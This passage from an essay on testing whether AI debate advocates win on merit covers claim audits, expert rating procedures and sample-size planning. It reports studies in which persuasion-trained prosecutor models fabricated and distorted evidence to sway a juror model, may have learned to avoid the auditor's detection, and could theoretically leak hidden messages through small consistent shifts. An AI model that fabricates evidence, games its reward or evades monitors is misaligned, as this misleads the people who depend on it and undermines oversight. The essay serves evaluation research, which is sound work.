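The padding, the random text and the repeated conclusion were each the same length as the original reasoning. Meaningless text produced about four fifths as much gain as the original reasoning, and repeating the conclusion produced more. Content made some difference, since another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning. That reasoning may have contradicted the argument, but it also wasn't necessarily the same length as the original.

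The advocate always argued for a wrong answer, so we can't tell from these figures whether genuine reasoning has a bigger advantage over padding when the advocate argues for the correct answer. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a preference for either position would affect all the rates. Human judges would presumably notice a page of random text, but an experimenter who uses AI judges can't assume that a longer case won because of the facts in it.

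AI judges don't all prefer more arguments, either. In Suttle and Lillis's legal trials, the advocate with more arguments won significantly more often with five of the twenty judge configurations and significantly less often with three. It won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged with reasoning switched on, but 43% with Gemini 3 Pro at its lower reasoning setting. Other differences between the advocates could explain these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 arguments per submission and the other advocates between 3.5 and 3.8, so a judge that favored Claude's submissions for another reason would seem to prefer quantity. Because of the word limit, an advocate with more arguments also had less room to develop each one.

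### Volume that informs or overwhelms

A judge who hears 37 claims may know more than one who hears 12, or may just have given up checking them. People in the 2026 experiment seemed largely unable to pick out the false claims. The share of an advocate's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people thought the advocate had lied or made things up. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises the possibility that a large volume of apparent facts persuades people about equally well of accurate and inaccurate beliefs.

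Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI had overwhelmed listeners by surveying them again five to ten months later. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had left people no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than the human advocates'. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human advocates kept 5%. This is only weak evidence that people had considered the claims carefully, because the remaining effects were 1.9 points for the AI and 0.4 for the human advocates. People can also remember a false claim for as long as a true one.

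A better test uses questions with known answers. The experimenter could give judges 3, 6 or 12 accurate claims from each side, and give half the judges a time limit. If the judges' accuracy rises with the number of claims, the extra claims are informative. If it falls only for the judges with a time limit, they probably had more to read than they could weigh.

### Rewarding an advocate for belief alone

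The political experiments had no fixed record, so the researchers had to check claims against web search results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with its own list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a larger model that played the juror. The juror saw only what the prosecutor presented, not the full list.

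Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward in training was

juror's final probability of guilt − juror's initial probability of guilt.

With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, this difference was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for the larger Qwen3-8B before training. Training raised both to 0.86. The trained prosecutors also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game and made over four times as many fabrications. The researchers' list of eleven misaligned strategies includes inventing evidence, distorting it, misstating the burden of proof and telling the juror what to believe.

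The fixed record makes fabrication measurable because it limits what a truthful prosecutor can say. Wei and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if it introduces a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date, that appears nowhere in the case's evidence or background. They count distorting a listed item as misrepresentation, and an unjustified inference as neither. In a case about a stolen bag, a trained prosecutor made a fabricated claim by citing surveillance video from a pub, although the cases date from 1674 to 1913. It also misrepresented the evidence by saying that only one of the defendants could get into the room where the bag was hidden, although according to the evidence the key was on the outside of the door.

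These prosecutors had unusually good conditions for inventing evidence. The researchers told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything it revealed was true. A more suspicious juror might have rewarded fabrication less. The prosecutors also had no opponent to expose them, unlike the debaters in earlier experiments whose training improved judge accuracy.

The fabrications weren't all deliberate. When Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutors fabricated claims along with the real evidence, the prosecutors sometimes accepted the claims as true, and more often after longer training. A fabrication count therefore includes every fabricated claim an advocate made to the judge, whether or not the advocate was lying.

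The researchers tried several remedies. Telling the prosecutor which strategies to avoid, and first training it on clean examples, reduced misaligned strategies at the start, but the effect faded once training rewarded only the change in belief. Models trained to recognise fabrications did so almost perfectly, but kept using misaligned strategies about as often as before.

Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy, so using three such strategies would cancel the largest possible gain with the sceptical juror. The penalties and instructions about what to avoid together reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Adding clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. The penalties were more effective against pressure on the juror than against distortion.

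The penalised prosecutors were also less persuasive. With penalties and instructions, training increased the change in the juror's belief by 27% and 26%, compared with about 75% and 130% when the reward depended on belief alone. With the clean examples, the increases were 31% and 49%. Misconduct may not account for the whole difference, because the penalties may also have discouraged the models from trying new legitimate arguments.

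An advocate can avoid all eleven strategies and still win for reasons other than the merits. Wei and colleagues class 31 other strategies as aligned, including time pressure and telling people things that confirm their existing beliefs.

### True evidence that misleads

An advocate can mislead a judge while sticking to the record. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort the truth using only facts, draws on earlier research into how people do this. People can create a false impression by choosing which true statements to include and emphasise. The order of the arguments or the precision of a number can also affect how listeners interpret them.

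Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, explain why rewarding correct verdicts doesn't prevent this. Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An advocate arguing that it is may have several sets of true evidence and can choose the one that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict from accurate claims, but also forms a view about who is to blame that nobody tested in the debate.

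Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which an advocate reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly in the same direction. An opponent who checks one report at a time can't distinguish the shift from ordinary error, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a lot about the hidden message while hardly affecting the verdict. They propose averaging the errors over many rounds, which tends to cancel random errors but leaves a consistent shift. Checking 100 rounds together can therefore reveal a shift a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. This result is theoretical and doesn't come from an experiment on judges.

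An audit can use the same idea by recording which answer each small inaccuracy favours. Changing "about half" to "most" or "a few days" to "the next day" doesn't look serious. But if S makes ten such changes and all of them favour S's answer, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. If each error were equally likely to favour either answer, all ten would favour S's only about once in a thousand times.

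Omissions are harder to judge, because every advocate with a word limit leaves something out. Before the trials, people who know the whole record could list the few most important pieces of evidence for each answer, and the audit would count only omissions of that evidence. The human consultant who mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice would fail the audit, even if every claim was accurate. In a debate the opponent may supply the missing evidence, so the experimenter should also record whether the judge saw it.

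### Mistakes in the audit

Counts of claims can be unreliable. When Suttle and Lillis's research assistants disagreed on the number of arguments in a text, the first author chose between their counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's counts for the same texts correlated with the resulting figures at only 0.55. Random counting errors usually make the relationship between the number of claims and winning look weaker than it is. An experimenter can at least repeat the analysis with a broader and a narrower definition of a claim to see whether the result changes.

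Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's claim counts with those of two professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.87. But they chose 198 messages whose counts ranged evenly from 0 to 10, while the average message in the study contained about 0.7 claims. High correlations are easier to get when counts vary that much, so the correlation on typical messages was probably lower. A correlation also doesn't reveal consistent overcounting, since a model that doubled every count would still correlate perfectly with the fact-checkers.

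AI auditors can also miss false claims. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven models with carefully refined false evidence, which raised their belief in false claims by 93% on average. It's therefore safer to show an auditor each claim and the record, but not the advocate's arguments.

Wei and colleagues found that an AI auditor couldn't reliably identify fabrications when they simply asked it to. They got better results by having it list the evidence the prosecutor had used, the facts the prosecutor had invented, and any other unsupported statements. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on misaligned strategies in 30 games, but seeing those verdicts may have influenced them.

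The auditor's verdicts also determined the penalties in training, so the prosecutors may have learned partly to avoid detection. This is less of a concern because some of the 30 games came from penalised prosecutors, but a sample that small could miss a few tricks that the auditor overlooks.

An auditor that misses more of one advocate's fabrications than the other's can misjudge which advocate is more honest. If both advocates invent ten facts, and the auditor catches five of the stronger advocate's plausible ones and nine of the weaker advocate's crude ones, the stronger advocate will look more honest. Planting known fabrications of both kinds would show how much the auditor's catch rate differs between them.

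## Asking experts to rate arguments blind

An audit can confirm that every claim in a case is accurate without showing that the claims add up to a good argument. Experts in the subject are the natural people to judge that. But their ratings take a long time to collect and experts often disagree, so ratings are most worthwhile for disputes with no agreed answer, such as the split appeals.

### Which argument would persuade a judge?

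Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare arguments from their fifteen appeal cases. Both graduates read the same 180 pairs, which covered every pairing of the four AI advocates, in every case, for each party. The two arguments in a pair always supported the same party. The graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge, and the advocates won this often:

| Advocate | Graduate 1 | Graduate 2 |
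|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the AI judges respond to some features that the graduates didn't consider important. That may be right, but each percentage comes from only 90 pairs. The margin of error is therefore about 10 points, and GPT-4o's place in the ranking could be partly due to chance.

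The graduates also disagreed with each other. They chose the same argument in 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, and two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If chance agreement were exactly 50%, kappa would be (0.556 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.11. The reported figure is 0.116 because chance agreement, which depends on how often each graduate gave each answer, was slightly below 50%. The graduates would be expected to agree about this often if they shared an opinion on 20 pairs and tossed coins for the other 160, matching on half of those. If they had tossed coins for all 180 pairs, they would have agreed on at least 100 about 8% of the time.

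The question the graduates answered is a bigger problem than the disagreement. A graduate who recognized that a slick argument was unsound should still have chosen it if they expected it to convince a judge. The ratings therefore measure predicted persuasiveness rather than merit.

Such predictions may not even be accurate. Researchers often defend them by pointing out that people who find a message more persuasive also tend to change their minds more. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that this correlation can't show that the higher-rated message persuades more. For example, some people may rate every message highly and also be easy to persuade. Ratings and persuasion would then be correlated even if the message with the lower average rating changed more minds.

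*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) is more favourable, and concludes that judgments of perceived effectiveness are valuable when actual persuasion is hard to measure. Expertise may also help. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. But such predictions are unnecessary when an experimenter already has win rates.

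### Defining a strong argument by its success

Persuasion researchers have had a similar problem for decades. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people who think carefully about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while people who don't are more influenced by cues such as the speaker's expertise. To test this, they needed strong and weak arguments, so they showed readers candidate arguments and told them to think about each one. They called an argument strong if the readers' thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable.

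In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe objected that this defines argument quality by its persuasive effect. If careful readers had failed to respond to the strong arguments, the researchers would have concluded that the arguments weren't strong. He had earlier compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried. The same circularity would ruin a study of advocates that counted S's arguments as better because judges favoured them, since S would then win with better arguments by definition.

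O'Keefe conceded that the strong messages looked better by ordinary standards, since their evidence was more relevant and their sources had less to gain. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) checked this for eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, all in favour of a compulsory final exam at universities. Two judges answered set questions about each argument, such as whether the evidence had another plausible explanation. For the strong arguments, 90% of the answers were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. The arguments classed as strong from readers' reactions were therefore also better by an independent standard.

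Readers' reactions still aren't a safe standard in general. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the classic materials mix up how well an argument is supported with how desirable its promised outcome is. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found that some "weak" arguments in persuasion studies promised outcomes that readers didn't want, which made them arguments against the proposal. For example, a reader may reject a proposed exam because it would make students anxious, without having found any flaw in the reasoning.

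The 2002 study also used new arguments that differed in how well they were supported but described equally desirable outcomes. In one strong argument, an exam had raised grades by 34%. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could explain the rise. Sixty students took part, and those who read the strong arguments were no more favourable to the exam than those who read the weak ones. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws, although half the students had read the flawed versions. An experiment this small could miss a moderate effect on opinions, but it suggests that readers rarely noticed the flaws.

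Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, makes the more general point that finding an argument strong, even if everyone does, doesn't show that people ought to find it strong. She recommends a Bayesian standard, which asks how much an argument should change a rational person's belief:

final odds = initial odds × (probability of the evidence if the answer is right ÷ probability of the evidence if it is wrong).

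Suppose a rater thinks Pashkov had a 30% chance of leaving the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car if he wanted a scapegoat, but only a 3% chance if he wanted trouble for the Americans. The ratio is 10, so a judge who started at 50% for the scapegoat answer should move to about 91%. If Pashkov's remark about a disturbance near the United States is half as likely under the scapegoat answer as under the other one, the judge should then move back down to about 83%.

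The rater still has to estimate the probabilities, and Hahn acknowledges that probability theory can't establish whether the premises are true. The advantage over asking whether an argument seems strong is that the rater has to consider how the evidence could have come about if the answer were wrong.

If the standard for good argument doesn't depend on what persuades people, researchers can test whether good practice is persuasive. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) describes a review of 17 studies of one such practice, stating one's conclusion openly. Doing so made arguments slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.10.

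### Logic, rhetoric and reasonableness

Researchers who study argument quality usually divide it into three dimensions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) use definitions that come down to these questions:

| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Logic, or cogency | Are the premises worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it? |
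| Rhetoric, or effectiveness | Does the argument persuade its intended audience? |
| Reasonableness | Does it help to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, including by answering counterarguments? |

Cogency is the closest of these to merit. Effectiveness is persuasiveness, so an experimenter who wants to know why S persuades judges shouldn't include it in a measure of how good S's arguments are. Reasonableness mixes merit and persuasiveness, since answering a counterargument is usually a merit but an audience may accept a bad answer.

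A single overall quality score does not show these distinctions. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes a corpus in which three experts scored online debate posts on fifteen aspects of quality. Overall quality correlated most strongly with cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, so an advocate might raise its overall score through rhetoric alone.

Scoring each quality separately can show where arguments differ, which an overall score would obscure. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared 30 evidence cards prepared by student debaters with cards that GPT-4 made from the same texts. The two sets scored about equally on credibility and emotional appeal, but the students' cards scored higher on logical reasoning.

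The three standard dimensions don't cover everything an experimenter needs. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) lists clarity as an aspect of effectiveness, so an experimenter who wants to separate clarity from rhetoric has to add a question about it. The dimensions also don't cover whether a point is new.

### A rating procedure

For a comparison of S and W, the procedure could go like this:

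1. Pair an argument by S with one by W for the same answer to the same dispute. Otherwise raters may simply prefer the argument for the answer they already believe.
2. Blind the raters by removing anything that reveals who wrote each argument or whether it won. Where the content survives it, also rewrite both arguments in the same neutral style.
3. Show the arguments in random order, with the record they draw on, and let raters answer "equal" or "cannot judge".
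4. Ask the following questions separately.
5. At the end, ask raters to guess who wrote each argument.

| Quality | Question |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Which argument has premises that the record better supports, and gives better reason to accept its conclusion if they are true? |
| Relevance | Which argument relies more on facts that would be less likely if the answer were wrong? |
| Novelty | Which argument makes more important points that are missing from this list? |
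| Persuasiveness | Which argument would be more likely to persuade a judge? |

What seems new to a rater depends on what they have read, so raters need a list of known points to judge novelty against. The list could contain the points that several other advocates found in the same dispute. A fabricated point would also be missing from the list, so a novel point should count as evidence that an advocate finds better arguments only if it is sound.

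It's best to have different people rate soundness and persuasiveness. A rater who has just called an argument persuasive may be reluctant to call it unsound, which would make the two qualities look more closely related than they are.

Raters may also agree more when the questions are specific. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators assess 51 debates without telling them that some debaters were AI systems. The annotators' average kappa was 0.86 (weighted to give partial credit for near misses) on questions such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered counterarguments, but only 0.41 on who had won. Some of the specific questions were easy, such as whether the speaker had given any reasons, and the annotators had helped refine the instructions in a trial round. The difference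 may therefore be smaller for harder questions about soundness.

Asking a simpler question doesn't necessarily improve agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* describes a study that asked people which of two arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech. Their average kappa was 0.12, almost the same as the law graduates'.

### How many raters are enough

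Averaging the opinions of several raters cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 0.8 means that if a second panel of the same size rated the same pairs, its average scores would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.8. Treating the law graduates' kappa of 0.116 as the reliability of one rater, the number needed is

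k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.116) ÷ (0.116 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 30.5,

or 31 raters. If one rater's reliability were 0.41, six would be enough.

This is an approximation, because the formula takes a correlation between raters, which equals kappa only if the raters use each answer equally often. It also assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make independent mistakes. With 180 pairs, the margin of error for kappa runs from just below zero to about 0.26. The experimenter would need 12 raters if the true kappa is 0.26, but no number would be enough if it is zero, because the raters would have no shared opinion to average.

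An experimenter needs a panel this large only to score individual pairs, for example to see whether judges agree with the experts on the same disputes. To learn whether raters prefer S's arguments on average, collecting more pairs is better than adding raters per pair. At a reliability of 0.116, having 30 raters judge each of 30 pairs gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Having one rater judge each of 900 pairs uses the same number of ratings but reduces the margin to about 3 points, provided the pairs come from many different disputes.

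AI raters would be much cheaper, and some agree with people fairly well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that a 31-billion-parameter model agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They also tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that members of the public had scored, and excluded pairs where reversing the order changed the model's choice. On the rest, it chose the higher-scoring argument 95% of the time when people's preference was strongest, but only 57% of the time when the arguments were nearly tied. If S and W are close, this model wouldn't be much help. Using 31 copies of it wouldn't replace 31 experts either, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

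### More persuasive but rated worse

Ratings of quality and success with a judge can point in opposite directions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas. They first asked each model the questions several times and in different words, and treated its consistent answer as its belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged the debates. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed.

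A different model, GPT-5-chat, rated the quality of the arguments. It compared arguments the same debater had made for and against its own belief, without being told who wrote them or what the debater believed. It usually rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. No human rated either persuasiveness or quality.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the models may resemble human liars, who have to work harder and often tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison extends to AI. The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku gave its usual answer to a question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often when defending those beliefs, even with ordinary arguments.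 A debater arguing against those beliefs would have needed to explain more and give more evidence, so its arguments could score well on those criteria and still lose.

The ratings also didn't measure soundness. An argument can be clear, relevant and full of examples without giving good reason to accept its conclusion. And because each pair contained arguments for opposite answers, GPT-5-chat may have been reacting partly to the answers. To separate the effect of belief from the effect of the answer, an experimenter could compare two models' arguments for the same answer, where the first model believes it and the second doesn't. The experimenter could also include questions where only the second model believes the answer, so that the better writer isn't always the believer.

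### Biases that survive blinding

Experts can mistake style for soundness even when they don't know who wrote an argument. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on moral dilemmas by rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated higher in quality. Its answers became more decisive and used words like "must" and "should" much more often, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This shows that a model can learn to score higher on argument quality without getting better at moral judgment, though it doesn't prove that the arguments got worse, because the fables differ from the training task.

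The experimenter can measure how much style sways human raters by including some pairs that differ only in style, such as a confident and a cautious version of the same argument. If raters call the confident version sounder in 60% of these pairs, then rating the stronger advocate's arguments sounder than the weaker one's about as often needn't mean that the stronger advocate reasons better.

Raters may also recognise the author. In Wu and colleagues' study, the titles students gave their evidence cards averaged 16 words, while GPT-4's averaged 71, so anyone who had seen a few could probably have told them apart. This matters because de Wynter and Yuan found people were more critical of an AI's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

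Asking raters to guess the author shows whether the blinding worked, but not how much a failure affected the scores. A rater may guess that an argument came from an AI because they thought it was bad. A better check is to give a separate group of raters the same arguments, each randomly labeled as coming from a person or from an AI. Any difference in scores between the two labels must come from the raters' expectations.

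Experts can also agree because they share the same professional fashions. Lawyers trained to start with a statute's text may mark down any argument about its purpose, and their agreement would look like evidence of quality. GPT-5.1 relied on purpose less than the other advocates did, so such a preference could have helped it with both law graduates. An experimenter can recruit raters from different schools of thought and check whether S leads in each group.

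Published figures may overstate how much experts agree, for a similar reason. In the corpus with fifteen aspects of quality, agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* notes that the three experts had all co-written the paper that introduced the scores. According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), they were selected from a pool of seven for their agreement in a pilot study. Experts not selected this way would probably agree less. The 31-billion-parameter model's ratings matched those of the same three people, so that result may not extend to other experts either.

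Finally, experts may miss flaws in the time they have. The students who overlooked the switch from lectures to tutorials weren't experts, but they had the explanation in front of them. Careful thought also doesn't prevent every mistake. O'Keefe cites evidence that people thinking hard about a message still give a single example too much weight compared with statistics.

An experimenter can measure how often raters miss flaws by planting some of varying difficulty and giving some raters ten minutes per pair and others an hour. If the raters given an hour catch more of the planted flaws and S's lead in soundness ratings shrinks, S was probably benefiting from flaws that take time to find. If they catch more and S's lead holds, its arguments are more likely to be sound, although extra time can't reveal flaws that no rater is able to find.

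## Combining the tests and reading mixed results

Each test leaves open some other explanation of S's wins, so it makes sense to run several on the same arguments. Suppose a research group has two AI advocates, S and W, and wants to know whether to reward S's wins in further training. It collects 240 disputes. Half have known answers and depend on a story that the judge can't read, like the Pashkov dispute, and half are split appeals with no agreed answer. S and W each write a case for each answer to every dispute, which makes 960 cases. Five AI models act as judges. The group runs every comparison with both assignments of sides, in both orders and with all five judges, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 trials per dispute.

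### Which test to run first

The group starts by putting S's cases against W's as written. If S wins about half the time and the judges aren't guessing, there is no advantage to explain and the study can stop. The same trials also measure the truth advantage in disputes with known answers.

The audit of claims comes next, because if a fabricated fact helps S win, restyling and swapping would both attribute that advantage to S's points. A language model then rewrites all the cases in neutral prose. For the swap, W writes up S's list of points for one answer and its own list for the other. Because W writes both cases, each list should win 50% of the time if their points are equally persuasive. Expert ratings come last because they cost the most, and because raters can then read the neutral versions, which make it harder to recognise the author.

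Because every test uses the same 960 cases, the group can compare verdicts on two versions of one case. But if S happened to write unusually well, that would affect every test. Suttle and Lillis had each advocate write five arguments for each side of each case, which reduces this risk.

### What to register in advance

Registering a plan means publishing it with a date before collecting the results. The group's plan should state what counts as a point, whether clarity counts as merit, and how small a lead has to be before the group will ignore it. Here that is anything below a 55% win rate. The plan should also list what would count against each explanation:

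| Explanation of S's wins | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| S has more persuasive points | When W writes up both lists, S's points win less than 55% of the time |
| S presents its points better | S's lead is just as large in neutral prose, and S does no better than W at writing up the same list |
| S misleads the judge | S's lead is just as large after the group removes the false claims and restores important evidence that S left out |

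For the first row, the whole margin of error has to lie below 55%, so a lack of statistical significance isn't enough. The other two rows need a similar limit on how much S's lead may change.

Persuasive points aren't necessarily good ones, so the group adds a test of merit. S's points pass only if substituting them for W's makes judges more accurate on the disputes with known answers.

The plan also covers practical problems, such as unclear verdicts and lost access to a model. Without a rule for these cases, the group could choose whichever option gives the result it prefers. Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 verdicts, all from small models, because the judge didn't clearly name a winner. They didn't infer a winner from the judge's reasoning, partly because it sometimes contradicted the party the judge named. They also lost access to Gemini 3 Pro before a follow-up experiment, so they switched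 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the original trials with it.

The plan also has to allow for the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which for ten tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

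### Reading the results

Suppose S gets these results:

| Comparison | Known answers | Open disputes |
|---|---|---|
| S's cases beat W's, as written | 65% | 66% |
| S's cases beat W's, in neutral prose | 62% | 56% |
| S's points beat W's, with W writing up both | 61% | 52% |
| The same, without the false claims | 58% | 52% |
| Experts call S's argument sounder | 57% | 51% |

The margin of error is about 3 points for the judges' verdicts and 5 for the experts' ratings.

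On the disputes with known answers, S's arguments account for most of its lead. S is 15 percentage points above 50% when it writes its own cases and 11 above when W does all the writing. Removing the false claims reduces the lead from S's arguments by 3 percentage points. If removing the same number of accurate claims reduces it by 1, the false claims helped S slightly more than accurate ones did.

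But suppose S wins 75% of the time with the true answer and 55% with the false one. Judge accuracy is then 60%. If it was 58% in debates between two copies of W, S has barely changed the judge's accuracy. S's points are more persuasive and most of its claims are true, but it finds good material for wrong answers nearly as well as for right ones. The group's test of merit would probably fail.

On the open disputes, S seems to win mainly by writing better. Its lead falls from 16 points to 6 in neutral prose, and to 2 when W writes up both lists. The gap between 6 and 2 may be due to chance or to the order of S's arguments, which the neutral rewrite keeps and the swap shuffles. The margin of error around the 52% reaches 55%, so the group can't quite conclude that S's points make no difference.

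The results therefore differ between the two kinds of dispute, and averaging them would hide this. S may be good at finding decisive passages, and the appeals may contain none. Or legal arguments may lose more than quotations do when reduced to a list. To find out, the group can check whether S's original cases beat the versions S rebuilds from its own lists, and whether the difference is larger for the appeals.

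Other studies will produce other combinations:

| Result | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| S's lead survives neutral restyling and follows its points | S finds more persuasive points | Whether the claims are true and judges become more accurate |
| S's lead vanishes under restyling | S wins through style | Whether judges can still tell strong cases from weak ones in neutral prose |
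| S's lead follows its points, but the claims are false | S wins by misinforming the judge | Whether the lead shrinks more without the false claims than without as many true ones |
| S needs both its own points and its own writing | The two reinforce each other, or W garbles S's points | Whether a third writer gets the same result |
| Judges prefer S's arguments but experts don't | Judges respond to something that experts discount | Whether experts from another school agree |
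| Experts prefer S's arguments but judges don't | S reasons better than it explains | Whether judges can restate S's points |
| S's points win on known-answer questions but not on open ones | S is good at finding decisive evidence, which open questions may lack | Whether the lists kept the reasoning behind each point |
| S wins equally often with true and false answers, using accurate claims | S finds good evidence for either answer | Whether the lead shrinks when the judge sees what both sides left out |

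When experts and judges disagree, we shouldn't assume the experts are right. We can ask both groups to compare opposing cases in disputes with known answers and see which group favours the true answer more often. The more accurate group deserves more trust on open disputes, but only to the extent that those disputes resemble the ones with known answers.

### How many trials the study needs

Suppose S's true win rate in one of these comparisons is 55%. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent trials it needs is

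n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780.

Trials on the same dispute aren't independent. S may have found the decisive passage in one story and missed it in another, and every trial on that story will reflect this. If each dispute has m trials and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same dispute, the group has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 trials per dispute and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the study needs about 2,270 trials. A correlation of 0.1 means that S's win rate, averaged over both sides, has a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points across disputes. The group should estimate the correlation in a pilot study.

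The same formula shows why more disputes help more than more repeats:

| Trials per dispute | Disputes needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 431 | 862 |
| 4 | 255 | 1,020 |
| 20 | 114 | 2,280 |
| 100 | 86 | 8,600 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the group would need 79 disputes. Repeating a trial improves the estimate of how S does on that dispute, but doesn't show how S would do on another. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, each judge decided about 1,200 trials on fifteen cases. At a correlation of 0.1, these would give as much information as about 135 independent trials, and more repeats could never raise that number above 150.

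Side-flipping lowers the correlation by cancelling a judge's preference for one party in a dispute. Suttle and Lillis found that GPT-5.1, at its lower reasoning setting, significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases when the advocates hadn't seen the real arguments.

Comparing two versions of an argument takes more trials than comparing one win rate with 50%. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% after restyling takes about 1,560 independent trials of each version. But AI judges can decide the same trial in both versions. If only 15% of the verdicts change, about 470 pairs of trials are enough, before allowing for repeated trials of the same dispute.

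The assumed size of the effect matters just as much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* planned for at least 200 human judges in ten groups, enough to detect a "medium" interaction between the type of debate and the judges' earlier beliefs. For judges who are right about half the time, that means differences of about 12 percentage points in a typical group. The study recruited more than twice as many judges, but some of its comparisons are still imprecise. Some judges answered a question about the topic they had just seen debated, and others answered one about a related topic. Because the two groups were about equally accurate, the researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related topics. But the margin of error on the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so a large loss is also possible.

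### What the whole set can't remove

Finding points and wording them are partly the same skill, and even thousands of disputes can't fully separate them. S may look for points that suit its way of writing and pass over others that W could have used well. When the group gives S's points to W, it tests a combination that would never arise naturally, so the result measures only how well S's points work when W argues them.

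Judges and raters may also share a blind spot. If seven raters each miss a flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all seven will miss it only about once in 5,000 cases. If they miss it for the same reason, such as their training, adding raters hardly helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* found no significant gain in accuracy from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when they mixed different models and personas, but panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, and wrong answers more often than correct ones in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also included models that may have been better judges, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

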